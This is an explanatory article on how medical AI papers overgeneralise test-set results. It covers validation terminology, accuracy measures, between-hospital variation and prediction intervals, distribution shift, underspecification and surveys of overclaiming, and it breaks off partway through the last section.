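# From Test Sets to Clinics: Overgeneralised Performance Claims in Medical AI

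## What test sets measure and what clinical claims assert

Medical AI models take in patient data, such as an X-ray, a scan or a set of blood results, and return a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. Developers usually test such a model by running it on past cases whose diagnosis they already know and counting how often it is right. Authors then draw wider conclusions from the count, for example that the model detects a disease or that hospitals could begin to use it. An overgeneralised claim is a conclusion that covers more patients, sites, devices or uses than the evidence does. These claims are a practical problem because accuracy varies with the patients, the equipment and the way staff work, and a model that does well on its developers' own data often does worse elsewhere.

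One example is enough to introduce most of the terms. Developers at hospital A want a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays. They have 10,000 X-rays that the hospital took between 2018 and 2023, each labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" based on the radiologist's written report. For each X-ray, the finished model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means pneumonia is more likely.

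### Training, tuning and hold-out test sets

The developers first divide the archive into three sets. Suppose 8,000 X-rays form the training set. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels on these images as closely as possible. Another 1,000 form the tuning set. The developers build a dozen versions of the model with different settings, compare them on these images and keep the best. The last 1,000 form the hold-out test set. The developers don't use these images to build the model, and they measure the chosen version on them once.

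When a dozen versions of a model are compared on the same tuning images, the best scorer owes part of its lead to luck with those images, so its tuning score overstates how good it is. Repeatedly checking results on the test set inflates the test score in the same way. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that researchers who dislike a result may redraw a random split until they get a better result. The training and evaluation data must also come from different patients, as Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline on reporting clinical prediction models. If a patient's Monday X-ray is in the training set and the Thursday one is in the test set, the model may get the second right through something peculiar to that patient, such as an old rib fracture.

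Engineers and clinicians use the word "validation" for different steps, which causes confusion. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the engineering usage to a 1996 textbook by the statistician Brian Ripley, in which the "validation set" is the data used to tune a model. In medicine, validating a model meant testing it without altering it. Gulshan and colleagues followed the medical usage in 2016, when they published a model for diabetic eye disease in the medical journal *JAMA* and called their final test data the "validation set". A later team that tried to reproduce the work used "validation set" for the tuning data and had to point out the change.

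Regulators use "validation" in a third sense. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration reserves the word for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and asks manufacturers not to apply it to training or tuning. A reader therefore cannot tell from the phrase "a validated model" whether the model has been tested outside the place where it was developed. In the TRIPOD+AI statement, Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and replace the term with "evaluation".

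### Measures of accuracy

To score the model, the developers need a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as correct. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines it as the best available method for establishing the true state of the patient. At hospital A that method is the radiologist's report, which can still be wrong, because a CT scan sometimes shows a pneumonia that the radiologist missed on the plain X-ray. Any figure the developers compute measures agreement with those reports.

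Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test X-rays have the label "pneumonia". The prevalence, the share of the tested group with the disease, is then 10%. The developers pick an operating threshold, the score above which the model flags an image, and count:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Both are estimates from a limited number of images, so they carry a margin of error. The model flags 180 cases in total, and half of them are diseased.

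The proportion of flagged patients who actually have pneumonia depends heavily on prevalence. If the model is moved to a walk-in clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia, a generous assumption is that its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 10 have pneumonia, and the model flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 patients without pneumonia. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or one in twelve, are correct, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before.

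Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, so many papers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Suppose two images with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, the diseased image scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that set the threshold at 0.7 would catch one of the two pneumonias with no false alarms. At 0.3 it would catch both, with one false alarm. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so it doesn't show how many cases a hospital would miss at the threshold it actually used.

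The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so halving every score would not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. If only 5 do, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics at that level of risk will treat many people who do not need them, however well the model ranks its patients. Collins and colleagues expect calibration to suffer more often than ranking when a model performs poorly on new data.

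### Where the test cases come from

All of hospital A's figures so far come from a random split, so the test X-rays come from the same machines and the same kinds of patients as the training X-rays, and the same radiologists labelled them. Testing on data from the source that supplied the training data is called internal validation. Cross-validation is a form of internal validation in which the developers divide the archive into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the results. This makes better use of the images, but they all still come from hospital A. Collins and colleagues object to calling the training and test sets from a random split "independent", since both come from one dataset. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of 80 studies of AI against drug-resistant infections,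 identified seven that described a random split as "independent" or as "external validation".

In a temporal split, the developers train on X-rays from 2018 to 2022 and test on those from 2023. This can expose the effects of a new X-ray machine or an unusual influenza season. Whether it counts as external validation is disputed. Walston and colleagues note that several guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI, count it because the later data had no part in building the model. Other sources, including *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review of advice on the subject, accept the label but rank temporal validation as a weak form. It is weak evidence for a claim about other hospitals, because a later year at hospital A involves much the same catchment area, staff and labelling habits.

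A geographical split goes further. The developers collect X-rays from hospitals A to E, train on four and keep E for the test, so that E's patients and machines are new to the model. With enough sites, they can also rotate which one they hold out. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult with covid-19 will deteriorate, had data on 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. They built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this for every region. Collins and colleagues report AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that the method of building the model works across the UK, but less direct evidence about the finished model, because each round produces a slightly different one. One team also assembles all the data in such a design, and may apply the same rules for choosing and labelling patients at every site.

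External validation in the strict sense means testing the finished model, unchanged, on data from a different source, such as a hospital F that had no part in its development. If the staff at F first retrain the model on their own X-rays, they are testing a different model. Collins and colleagues consider a dataset chosen only for convenience a poor basis for judgement, and want the test data to represent a population in which someone intends to use the model. A good result on F's archive of hospital inpatients is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well in a walk-in clinic.

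### From accuracy to benefit

A claim that the model would help patients depends on four things being true: the model is accurate on a dataset, it is accurate in the target setting, its output changes what doctors decide, and the changed decisions leave patients better off. The target setting is the patients, equipment, staff and care pathway (the planned sequence of steps in a patient's care) for which a hospital intends the model. Any of the four can fail. The model may be less accurate at the clinic because the X-ray machines there are older than hospital A's. It may be just as accurate but make no difference, because the doctor had already listened to the patient's chest and prescribed antibiotics. Or it may prompt earlier treatment for people who would have recovered without any.

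Radiologists had a version of this chain long before they had AI. In 1991 the decision scientist Dennis Fryback and the radiologist John Thornbury set out a six-level hierarchy of efficacy for diagnostic imaging. Applied to the pneumonia model, the levels are as follows.

| Level | Efficacy | Question about the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical | Does the software run reliably and give the same score to the same X-ray? |
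| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy | How well do its flags agree with the reference standard? |
| 3 | Diagnostic thinking | Does a flag change the doctor's opinion of what is wrong? |
| 4 | Therapeutic | Does the doctor then manage the patient differently? |
| 5 | Patient outcome | Do patients recover faster, or do fewer of them die? |
| 6 | Societal | Are the benefits worth the cost to society? |

Fryback and Thornbury point out that each level is necessary for the ones above it but not sufficient, and *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on tests for infectious disease, repeats the point for laboratory diagnostics. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all belong to level 2. *Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by six radiology societies, says that imaging generally starts to add value for patients at level 4. It compares an excellent MRI of a 42-year-old who has had ordinary back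 pain for two weeks with an average head CT of a 25-year-old painter who has fallen off a ladder. The MRI is better on levels 1 and 2, but the CT may well do more good.

Researchers often treat accuracy as a stand-in for benefit because they assume that a correct diagnosis leads to effective treatment. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a review of radiology research, states that this assumption is often invalid and finds that studies seldom rise above the lower levels.

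"Efficacy" in this literature means benefit under ideal conditions, and no level of the hierarchy separates an AI system's accuracy on a research dataset from its accuracy in the hospital about to buy it. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, "local efficacy", because results from one institution may not carry over to another. Its place at the top is a little misleading, since locality is already an issue at level 2.

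### When a claim outruns its evidence

Overgeneralised conclusions are an old problem in medicine. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, examined the wording of 533 studies from four leading general medical journals, few of them about AI, and found that 52.5% stated results without limiting them to the country or population studied. They define a hasty generalisation as one that extends a result to a broader population when the sample is too small or too uniform, or when the researchers have given no reason to think the sample and the broader population are sufficiently alike. They quote the American Medical Association's guidelines for authors, which limit conclusions to the population that the sample represents.

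Peters and colleagues class a claim as restricted if, for instance, it is in the past tense or names the people studied. They class it as generalised if it is in the present tense with no such limit, as in "people with X benefit from Y", which could mean some people, most, or nearly all. Adding "may" or "can" does not make a claim restricted, because a hedge expresses less confidence without narrowing the range of people the claim covers.

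Hospital A's developers could write: "On 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, none of them used for training or tuning, the model flagged 90 of the 100 that radiologists had reported as pneumonia and 90 of the other 900." This sentence reports only what they counted. They could also write: "The model accurately detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and can support doctors in emergency departments." The second sentence omits the hospital, the reference standard and the false alarms, and its "chest X-rays" include those of children, those taken on portable machines and those from countries where tuberculosis is common. It also goes beyond accuracy to claim an effect on doctors' decisions, although no doctor used the model in the test. External validation at twenty hospitals would support the claim about accuracy but not the claim about supporting doctors. A trial with doctors at hospital A could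 support the latter claim, but only for that hospital.

An overgeneralised claim may turn out to be true. The model might work well at hospital B, and the developers might have good reasons to expect it to, such as identical machines and a similar mix of patients. The claim is overgeneralised because it is broader than the evidence and reasons offered for it. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, use the term "validation gap" for the difference between the setting where a model is tested and the setting where it is meant to be used, and want authors to describe it exactly. Of 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation, only 55.6% stated specifically what kind of transfer was tested, such as to a new site or a later period.

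A narrow claim also needs less evidence. If hospital A wants the model only for its own patients, a test on a large, representative sample of them is the right evidence of accuracy, and Collins and colleagues argue that immediate external validation may be unnecessary in that case. Whether a missing external test is a fault therefore depends on what the authors conclude. That is why the TRIPOD+AI checklist has authors state the target population and the model's intended purpose in the care pathway, and list any differences in setting, eligibility and outcome between the development and test data.

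## What a single test result can support, statistically

A hospital considering a model wants to know how well the model will perform on the hospital's own patients. A published test result can differ from that performance. The test included a limited number of patients, so chance affected the result (sampling error). Those patients also came from elsewhere, and performance varies between hospitals (between-site variation). Testing more patients from the same source reduces sampling error but not between-site variation.

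### Sampling error

A model that flags 45 of 50 patients with cancer has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but it might have flagged 42 or 48 of 50 other patients with cancer from the same hospital. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this chance variation by giving a range of true sensitivities that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. The Clopper-Pearson method, which statisticians call exact, gives an interval of about 78% to 97%. If the true sensitivity were 78.2%, the model would flag 45 or more of 50 patients only one time in forty, and if it were 96.7%, the model would flag 45 or fewer one time in forty.

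The width of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity depends on the number of cancers in the test set. If a model flags 45 of 50 cancers, the interval is the same in a test set of 10,000 scans as in a smaller one. If it flags 450 of 500 cancers, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%.

Methods for calculating 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time, but they don't always do so. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared common methods on 24 imaging tasks. The number of cases needed to reach about 95% ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the task, the measure of accuracy and how it was averaged.

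Even a well-calculated interval has a narrow meaning. André and colleagues explain that it measures how much the result would change with other test sets from the same population. In *Show and tell*, a critical review of medical AI research, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) add that confidence intervals mainly reflect the quantity of data and show little about whether the data are representative. The range of 78% to 97% applies to patients from the hospital that supplied the 50 cancers, so another hospital can't use it to estimate its own sensitivity.

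### Variation between hospitals

Statisticians describe variation between hospitals with a random-effects model, which they developed for pooling the results of separate studies. Its first line concerns a model's true performance at each site:

θⱼ = μ + uⱼ, where uⱼ has mean 0 and variance τ²

Here θⱼ is the true performance at site j, for example the AUC there. The average over all sites is μ, and uⱼ is the site effect, the amount by which site j lies above or below that average. The standard deviation of the site effects is τ. Nobody observes θⱼ directly, because every test has a limited number of patients. The second line adds the sampling error eⱼ to give the published result yⱼ:

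yⱼ = θⱼ + eⱼ

Researchers can estimate the typical size of eⱼ from the test data at one site, and the confidence interval expresses it. They can't estimate site effects this way. Suppose developers test their model at a single external hospital and find an AUC of 0.90. The average over all hospitals might be 0.90, with this one typical, or 0.82, with this one unusually favourable. One result can't separate μ from u₁, and it can't be used to estimate τ, because estimating a spread requires at least two values. Testing a million patients from the same hospital would shrink e₁ almost to nothing but leave u₁ unchanged.

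If a model's AUC averages 0.85 across sites with a between-site standard deviation of 0.05, and the site effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of sites have an AUC between about 0.75 and 0.95. About one site in six has an AUC above 0.90, and another one in six has an AUC below 0.80. Developers who happened to test at one of the favourable sites could report an AUC above 0.90 with a narrow confidence interval, which would be accurate for that hospital but too high for most others.

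The normal distribution is only an approximation here, since an AUC can't exceed 1. If the analyst instead assumes that the log-odds of the AUC are normally distributed, roughly the same spread gives a range of about 0.72 to 0.92. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* stresses that any statement about a new site depends on such an assumption.

*Pitfalls of single-study external validation* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on where it is tested. The study used data on 11,931 patients from 14 trials and registries to test a model that predicts recovery after a burst brain aneurysm. The researchers held out each dataset in turn, as the ISARIC 4C developers did with regions, and treated each of the 14 results as a separate published validation. The AUC ranged from 0.52, barely better than chance,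 to 0.84. A team testing the model on a single dataset would have discarded it if they had only the worst one, or reported a result above the internal estimate of 0.77 if they had only the best. The average AUC was 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.78, and six of the 14 results fell outside that interval. Some of the datasets were international trials, so the spread reflects differences in who took part as well as between hospitals.

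A large number of images can hide how few sites they came from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, collected more than 345,000 predictions from three AI models that answer questions about X-rays, to find the best way for a hospital to estimate a model's reliability from a small number of the hospital's own labelled cases. The images came from three institutions. Some methods looked better than others, but their advantage came mostly from one institution and was no longer conclusive when the analysis treated the institution as the unit. The 95% intervals that the researchers audited contained the observed result only 87% of the time, and less often at the most difficult institution.

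### Predicting performance at the next hospital

With results from several sites, researchers can calculate two intervals that are easy to confuse. The confidence interval for the average expresses how precisely they know μ. The prediction interval gives the range in which they expect the performance at a new, similar site to fall. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple formula for the second one:

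m ± t × √(T² + SE²)

Here m is the estimated average, T is the estimate of τ, and SE is the standard error of m. The multiplier t replaces 1.96 because T is uncertain, especially with few sites. Under Higgins and colleagues' convention, t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of sites.

The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that the estimates are 0.85 and 0.05 every time and that the test sets are large enough for sampling error to be negligible. SE is then 0.05 divided by the square root of k.

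| Sites | 95% confidence interval for the average | Multiplier t | 95% prediction interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 12.7 | 0.12 to 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 3.2 | 0.68 to 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 2.3 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 2.0 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 2.0 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

As the number of sites grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point, but the prediction interval stops shrinking at about 0.75 to 0.95, because that is the real spread between hospitals and no amount of data removes it. With three sites, the prediction interval includes every possible AUC. With two, the k − 2 degrees of freedom are zero and the formula gives no interval. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026), for example, applied the k − 2 rule to three sites and so had one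 degree of freedom.

The multiplier of 12.7 partly reflects the choice of convention. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc modification. According to *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, from the research network Cochrane, its review software RevMan uses either k − 1 or the ordinary normal multiplier, depending on the settings. With k − 1, the multiplier for three sites falls to 4.3, and the interval in the example becomes 0.60 to 1.10. That is less absurd but still runs from a nearly useless model to a perfect one. With ten sites, k − 2 and k − 1 give almost the same interval.

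Mátrai and colleagues also warn that these intervals are commonly misread. A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of sites only on average, over many repetitions of the whole exercise. In their simulations with few studies, most intervals covered nearly every site, while others covered far fewer than 95%. A reader of a single published interval can't tell which kind it is. A prediction interval from three or four hospitals therefore mainly shows how little is known about performance at another hospital.

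### What changes from one hospital to another

The value of τ describes how much performance varies, but not why. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the reasons into five types of distribution shift. The table lists these types with examples for the pneumonia model from hospital A.

| What changes | Castro and colleagues' term | Example | Possible correction |
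|---|---|---|---|
| Image acquisition | Acquisition shift | The clinic has an older X-ray machine | Convert images to a common format, or train the model to ignore differences between machines |
| Patient mix | Population shift | The clinic sees younger patients | Little needed in principle, if the training data included such patients |
| Disease spectrum | Manifestation shift | Pneumonias at the clinic are earlier and fainter | None without strong assumptions |
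| Prevalence | Prevalence shift | 1% of patients have pneumonia, not 10% | Adjust the predicted risks, if the new prevalence is known |
| Labelling | Annotation shift | The clinic's radiologists write "pneumonia" more readily | Relabel the images under common rules |

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that methods that deal well with acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift. If a model's results get worse, a hospital therefore needs to find out which type of shift it has before trying to repair the model.

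Acquisition shift can matter even when the images look fine to a radiologist. A CT scanner's software applies a kernel, a setting that makes the picture sharper or smoother, and the kernel affects how large a lung nodule measures. Because guidelines base follow-up on nodule size, a different kernel can reverse the recommendation for a patient whose condition has not changed, according to *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026). Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model trained on measurements taken under a looser protocol may also perform worse on those taken under a stricter one.

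Labelling shift changes a model's measured accuracy even if the model and the patients stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. If hospital A took its labels from one of these radiologists and hospital B from another, the model's scores on the same images would give two different sensitivities.

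Castro and colleagues suggest judging how vulnerable a label is to this problem by asking whether editing the image could have changed the label. An edit could change a radiologist's report, because the radiologist reads the image, and a model trained on such reports learns to imitate the radiologists who wrote them. An edit would not change a laboratory result, so that label depends on the laboratory's methods rather than the habits of image readers.

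### Prevalence and disease spectrum

Developers often test a model on equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases. Take 500 of each, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. The model correctly flags 450 diseased cases and wrongly flags 50 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. For any prevalence p, the share of positive results that are right is:

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

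At a prevalence of 1%, as in the walk-in clinic described earlier, the formula gives about 8% for the share of positive results that are correct. Raising that share to 90% with the same sensitivity would require a specificity of 99.9%. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls, with 90% correct at a prevalence of 50% and 99.9% correct at 1%. If a paper tests a model on a balanced set and reports that "90% of positive results were correct", that figure depends as much on the balance of the test set as on the model.

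Prevalence can differ widely between real datasets. Among the six findings that Yu and colleagues studied, it ranged from 0.1% to 9.3% in a Spanish hospital's archive and from 19% to 97% in an American one that drew on intensive care. Sicker patients explain only part of the difference. The American archive's automatic labelling software often recorded a finding as uncertain or left it unmentioned, and the researchers scored only definite labels. This left 3,912 of 18,547 judgements for one of the models, so the apparent prevalence depended partly on the labelling.

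Prevalence also affects predicted risks, but these can be corrected. At hospital A, where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds of pneumonia before the X-ray are 1 to 9. At the clinic, where 1% have it, they are 1 to 99, which is one-eleventh as high. If the model assigns an X-ray a risk of 50% at hospital A, or odds of 1 to 1, the same X-ray should have odds of 1 to 11 at the clinic, a risk of about 8%. The correction assumes that pneumonia looks the same on X-rays in both places, and that healthy lungs do too.

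That assumption often fails because of disease spectrum, the mix of mild and severe cases. Suppose the pneumonia model flags 98% of dense pneumonias and 60% of faint ones. At hospital A, where 80% of pneumonias are dense, its overall sensitivity is about 90%. At the clinic, where patients come earlier in the illness and only 30% are dense, it is about 71%. The model's sensitivity to each kind of pneumonia is unchanged, yet it misses almost three times as large a share of the cases.

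The way researchers collect cases can produce the same effect. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where the most reliable label comes from a biopsy. Doctors take biopsies only from lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels leaves out most of the ordinary moles that a model would be shown in general practice.

Spectrum also affects the AUC, since a model has more trouble ranking patients who resemble one another. Van Calster and colleagues report a comparison of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of tumours were malignant, and 0.85 to 0.93 at other centres, where 10% were. They also cite a study of 104 models for heart disease in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for the greater similarity of the external patients raised it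 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the choice of patients. An external AUC can therefore be lower without the model having learned something wrong, and may be higher only because the test cases were easy.

### How a fixed threshold fails while the AUC holds

Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that when a model moves to a new hospital, its scores may all shift up or down together. The AUC then stays the same, but the threshold chosen at the old hospital is no longer right.

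Suppose the pneumonia model's scores at hospital A form two bell curves. Healthy patients average 0.30 and patients with pneumonia average 0.556, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.428, halfway between the averages, gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the AUC is about 0.97. At hospital B an older machine produces paler images, and every score falls by 0.10. The table shows what happens if hospital B keeps hospital A's threshold.

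| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 61% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |

Hospital B would miss 39 of every 100 pneumonias instead of 10. This would look like perfect generalisation in a paper that reported only the AUC, or in one that chose a new threshold to suit hospital B's data, because the new threshold would return the sensitivity to 90%. Roberts and colleagues emphasise that in practice someone has to fix the threshold beforehand. A fair external test therefore applies the threshold from development and reports the resulting sensitivity and specificity. If the hospital intends to choose its own threshold, the test should reproduce that step, using one group of local patients to choose the threshold and another to measure performance.

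Predicted risks can fail in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues cite data on EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A surgeon who declined to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away more and more patients who could have had the operation safely. In de Winkel and colleagues' study, the AUC in the Utrecht registry was 0.76, slightly above average, although the actual odds of a poor recovery were only about a third of the predicted odds.

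The AUC is somewhat robust to changes in prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that it equals a model's accuracy averaged across different prevalences, which makes it useful for comparing methods when nobody has decided where they will be used. But a clinic has one prevalence and one threshold, and the average does not describe how a model performs there.

### Models that tie on the hold-out set

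So far the model has stayed the same while the hospitals changed, but the choice of model adds further uncertainty. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar sense, because many pairs of numbers solve it equally well. Likewise, 8,000 X-rays from hospital A may not determine which image features the model should use. One version may rely on lung texture and another on a brightness pattern that happens to suit hospital A's machines. If both have an AUC of 0.90 on the hold-out set, that result gives no reason to choose between them, and the choice may come down to the random numbers used to start training.

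D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in a model for diabetic eye disease intended for clinics. They trained ten copies on images from four types of camera, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUCs on 3,712 test images from these cameras. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a fifth type of camera, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to account for all of the extra variation (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten copies and one new camera are enough to show that the effect can occur, but not how large it usually is.

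D'Amour and colleagues' evidence from skin photographs is weaker, and they present it as exploratory. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied in accuracy from one skin type to another. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four skin types they tested. For the fourth, a darker type, the variation appeared somewhat larger than chance would produce (p = 0.03).

In one genetics study, researchers built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts pressure in the eye. The versions used different but closely correlated genetic markers, and all performed about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The correlation between a version's rank in the two groups was only 0.135, so results on British participants were almost no help in predicting which versions would work best on the others.

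This problem differs from the better-known one in which a model learns a shortcut because the shortcut helps on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention skin photographs on which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions. A model that uses the marks does better on such photographs than one that ignores them, so choosing the highest-scoring model favours one that relies on the marks. In an underspecified case, a version that would transfer well may be among those with equal scores. The hold-out test can't identify it, but a stress test can, because it uses data chosen to differ in a relevant way, such as images from an unfamiliar camera. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, compares stress tests to crash tests in the car industry.

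Underspecification also limits what an external validation supports. The site effect at hospital F is specific to the model version tested there. If the developers retrain the model, even with the same program and images, the new version could perform differently at hospital F without any change in its hold-out score.

### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that clinical prediction models "are never truly validated", because patient populations vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. A single external study covers only one place and period, so even a good result does not justify calling the model "externally valid". Collins and colleagues prefer "evaluation" to "validation", which they say suggests to readers that a model has met some set standard.

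The three reasons are well supported. The 14 validations by de Winkel and colleagues show how much performance can differ between groups of patients with the same diagnosis, and the EuroSCORE data show how much it can change within ten years. Whether this means that a model is never validated depends on what "validated" means. If it means that a model works everywhere and will go on working, then no model is validated, but neither is any drug, since drug trials also enrol particular patients in particular years. If it means that the evidence is good enough for a stated use, variation between hospitals rules out validation only if it is too large. For example, if a model tested at 30 hospitals has an average AUC of 0.85 and an estimated between-site standard deviation of 0.01, the prediction interval for the next hospital is 0.83 to 0.87. A similar hospital could reasonably rely on the model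 to rank its patients, although it would still need to check calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues imagine such a case, in which a model has good and consistent results in tens of locations. They call this finding "important and reassuring" but say there would still be no 100% guarantee for a new location. That is true, but hospitals never have such a guarantee for anything they buy. The argument is strongest when it concerns changes over time, because an interval calculated from past data contains no information about future changes in patients or treatment.

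It is also strong where the tested sites are a poor sample of hospitals. The prediction interval applies to sites similar to those already tested, and researchers tend to test where data are easy to obtain. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of models for intensive care, found that almost 80% of the studies with external validation used a version of MIMIC, a public database from a single American hospital, so results on MIMIC cover only one site no matter how many models are tested.

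Marconi and Cabitza defend a more permissive rule, under which a model can be considered externally valid if statistical tests or confidence intervals show that its performance is stable between internal data and external data from other settings. But two sites can agree by luck. With a between-site standard deviation of 0.05, two randomly chosen hospitals have true AUCs within 0.03 of each other about a third of the time. Small test sets make the rule even easier to pass. Suppose a model had 90% sensitivity in development and flags 41 of 50 cancers (82%) at a new hospital. The exact confidence interval is about 69% to 91%, which includes 90%, so performance counts as stable. If the model flags 410 of 500 cancers, also 82%, the interval is about 78% to 85% and the model fails. Van Calster and colleagues reject criteria of this kind as lacking scientific support, and cite rules of thumb of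 at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, usually the patients with the disease.

They also question journals that require an external validation with every new model, since this may lead authors to report a favourable result from a single setting. Under the between-site model, if developers test at five hospitals, with an average AUC of 0.85 and a between-site standard deviation of 0.05, and publish only the best result, that result will average about 0.91. Even if all five tests were free of error, the published result would overstate the expected AUC at the next hospital by about 0.06.

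## Surveys of published papers: how claims outrun results

Researchers survey published papers to find out how often authors go beyond their evidence. They draw a sample, compare each paper's conclusions with its data, and count the mismatches. In medical AI, these surveys cover five forms of overclaiming, which the table illustrates with the pneumonia model from hospital A.

| Form of overclaiming | What the authors write | What they did |
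|---|---|---|
| Superiority from a tiny margin | "Our model outperforms existing methods" | Counted 405 correct answers on 500 X-rays, against 400 for an older model |
| Clinical advice without outside data | "Emergency departments should adopt the model" | Tested it only on hospital A's X-rays |
| Strong wording | "A powerful and accurate tool" | Measured an AUC and never checked calibration |
| External validation in name only | "External validation confirmed the result" | Tested it on a random tenth of hospital A's archive |
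| Parity with clinicians | "The model performs as well as radiologists" | Compared it with four radiologists who saw only the images |

### Superiority from tiny margins

Papers that propose a new AI method usually include a table comparing its scores with those of several older methods, with the best score in bold. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined such comparisons in 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were on classification (sorting images into categories such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia") and 221 were on segmentation (outlining a structure such as a tumour). More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a test of statistical significance.

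The best method usually had only a small lead over the second-best. The median gap was 0.01 in accuracy (the share of images classified correctly) in classification papers and 0.01 in Dice score in segmentation papers. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

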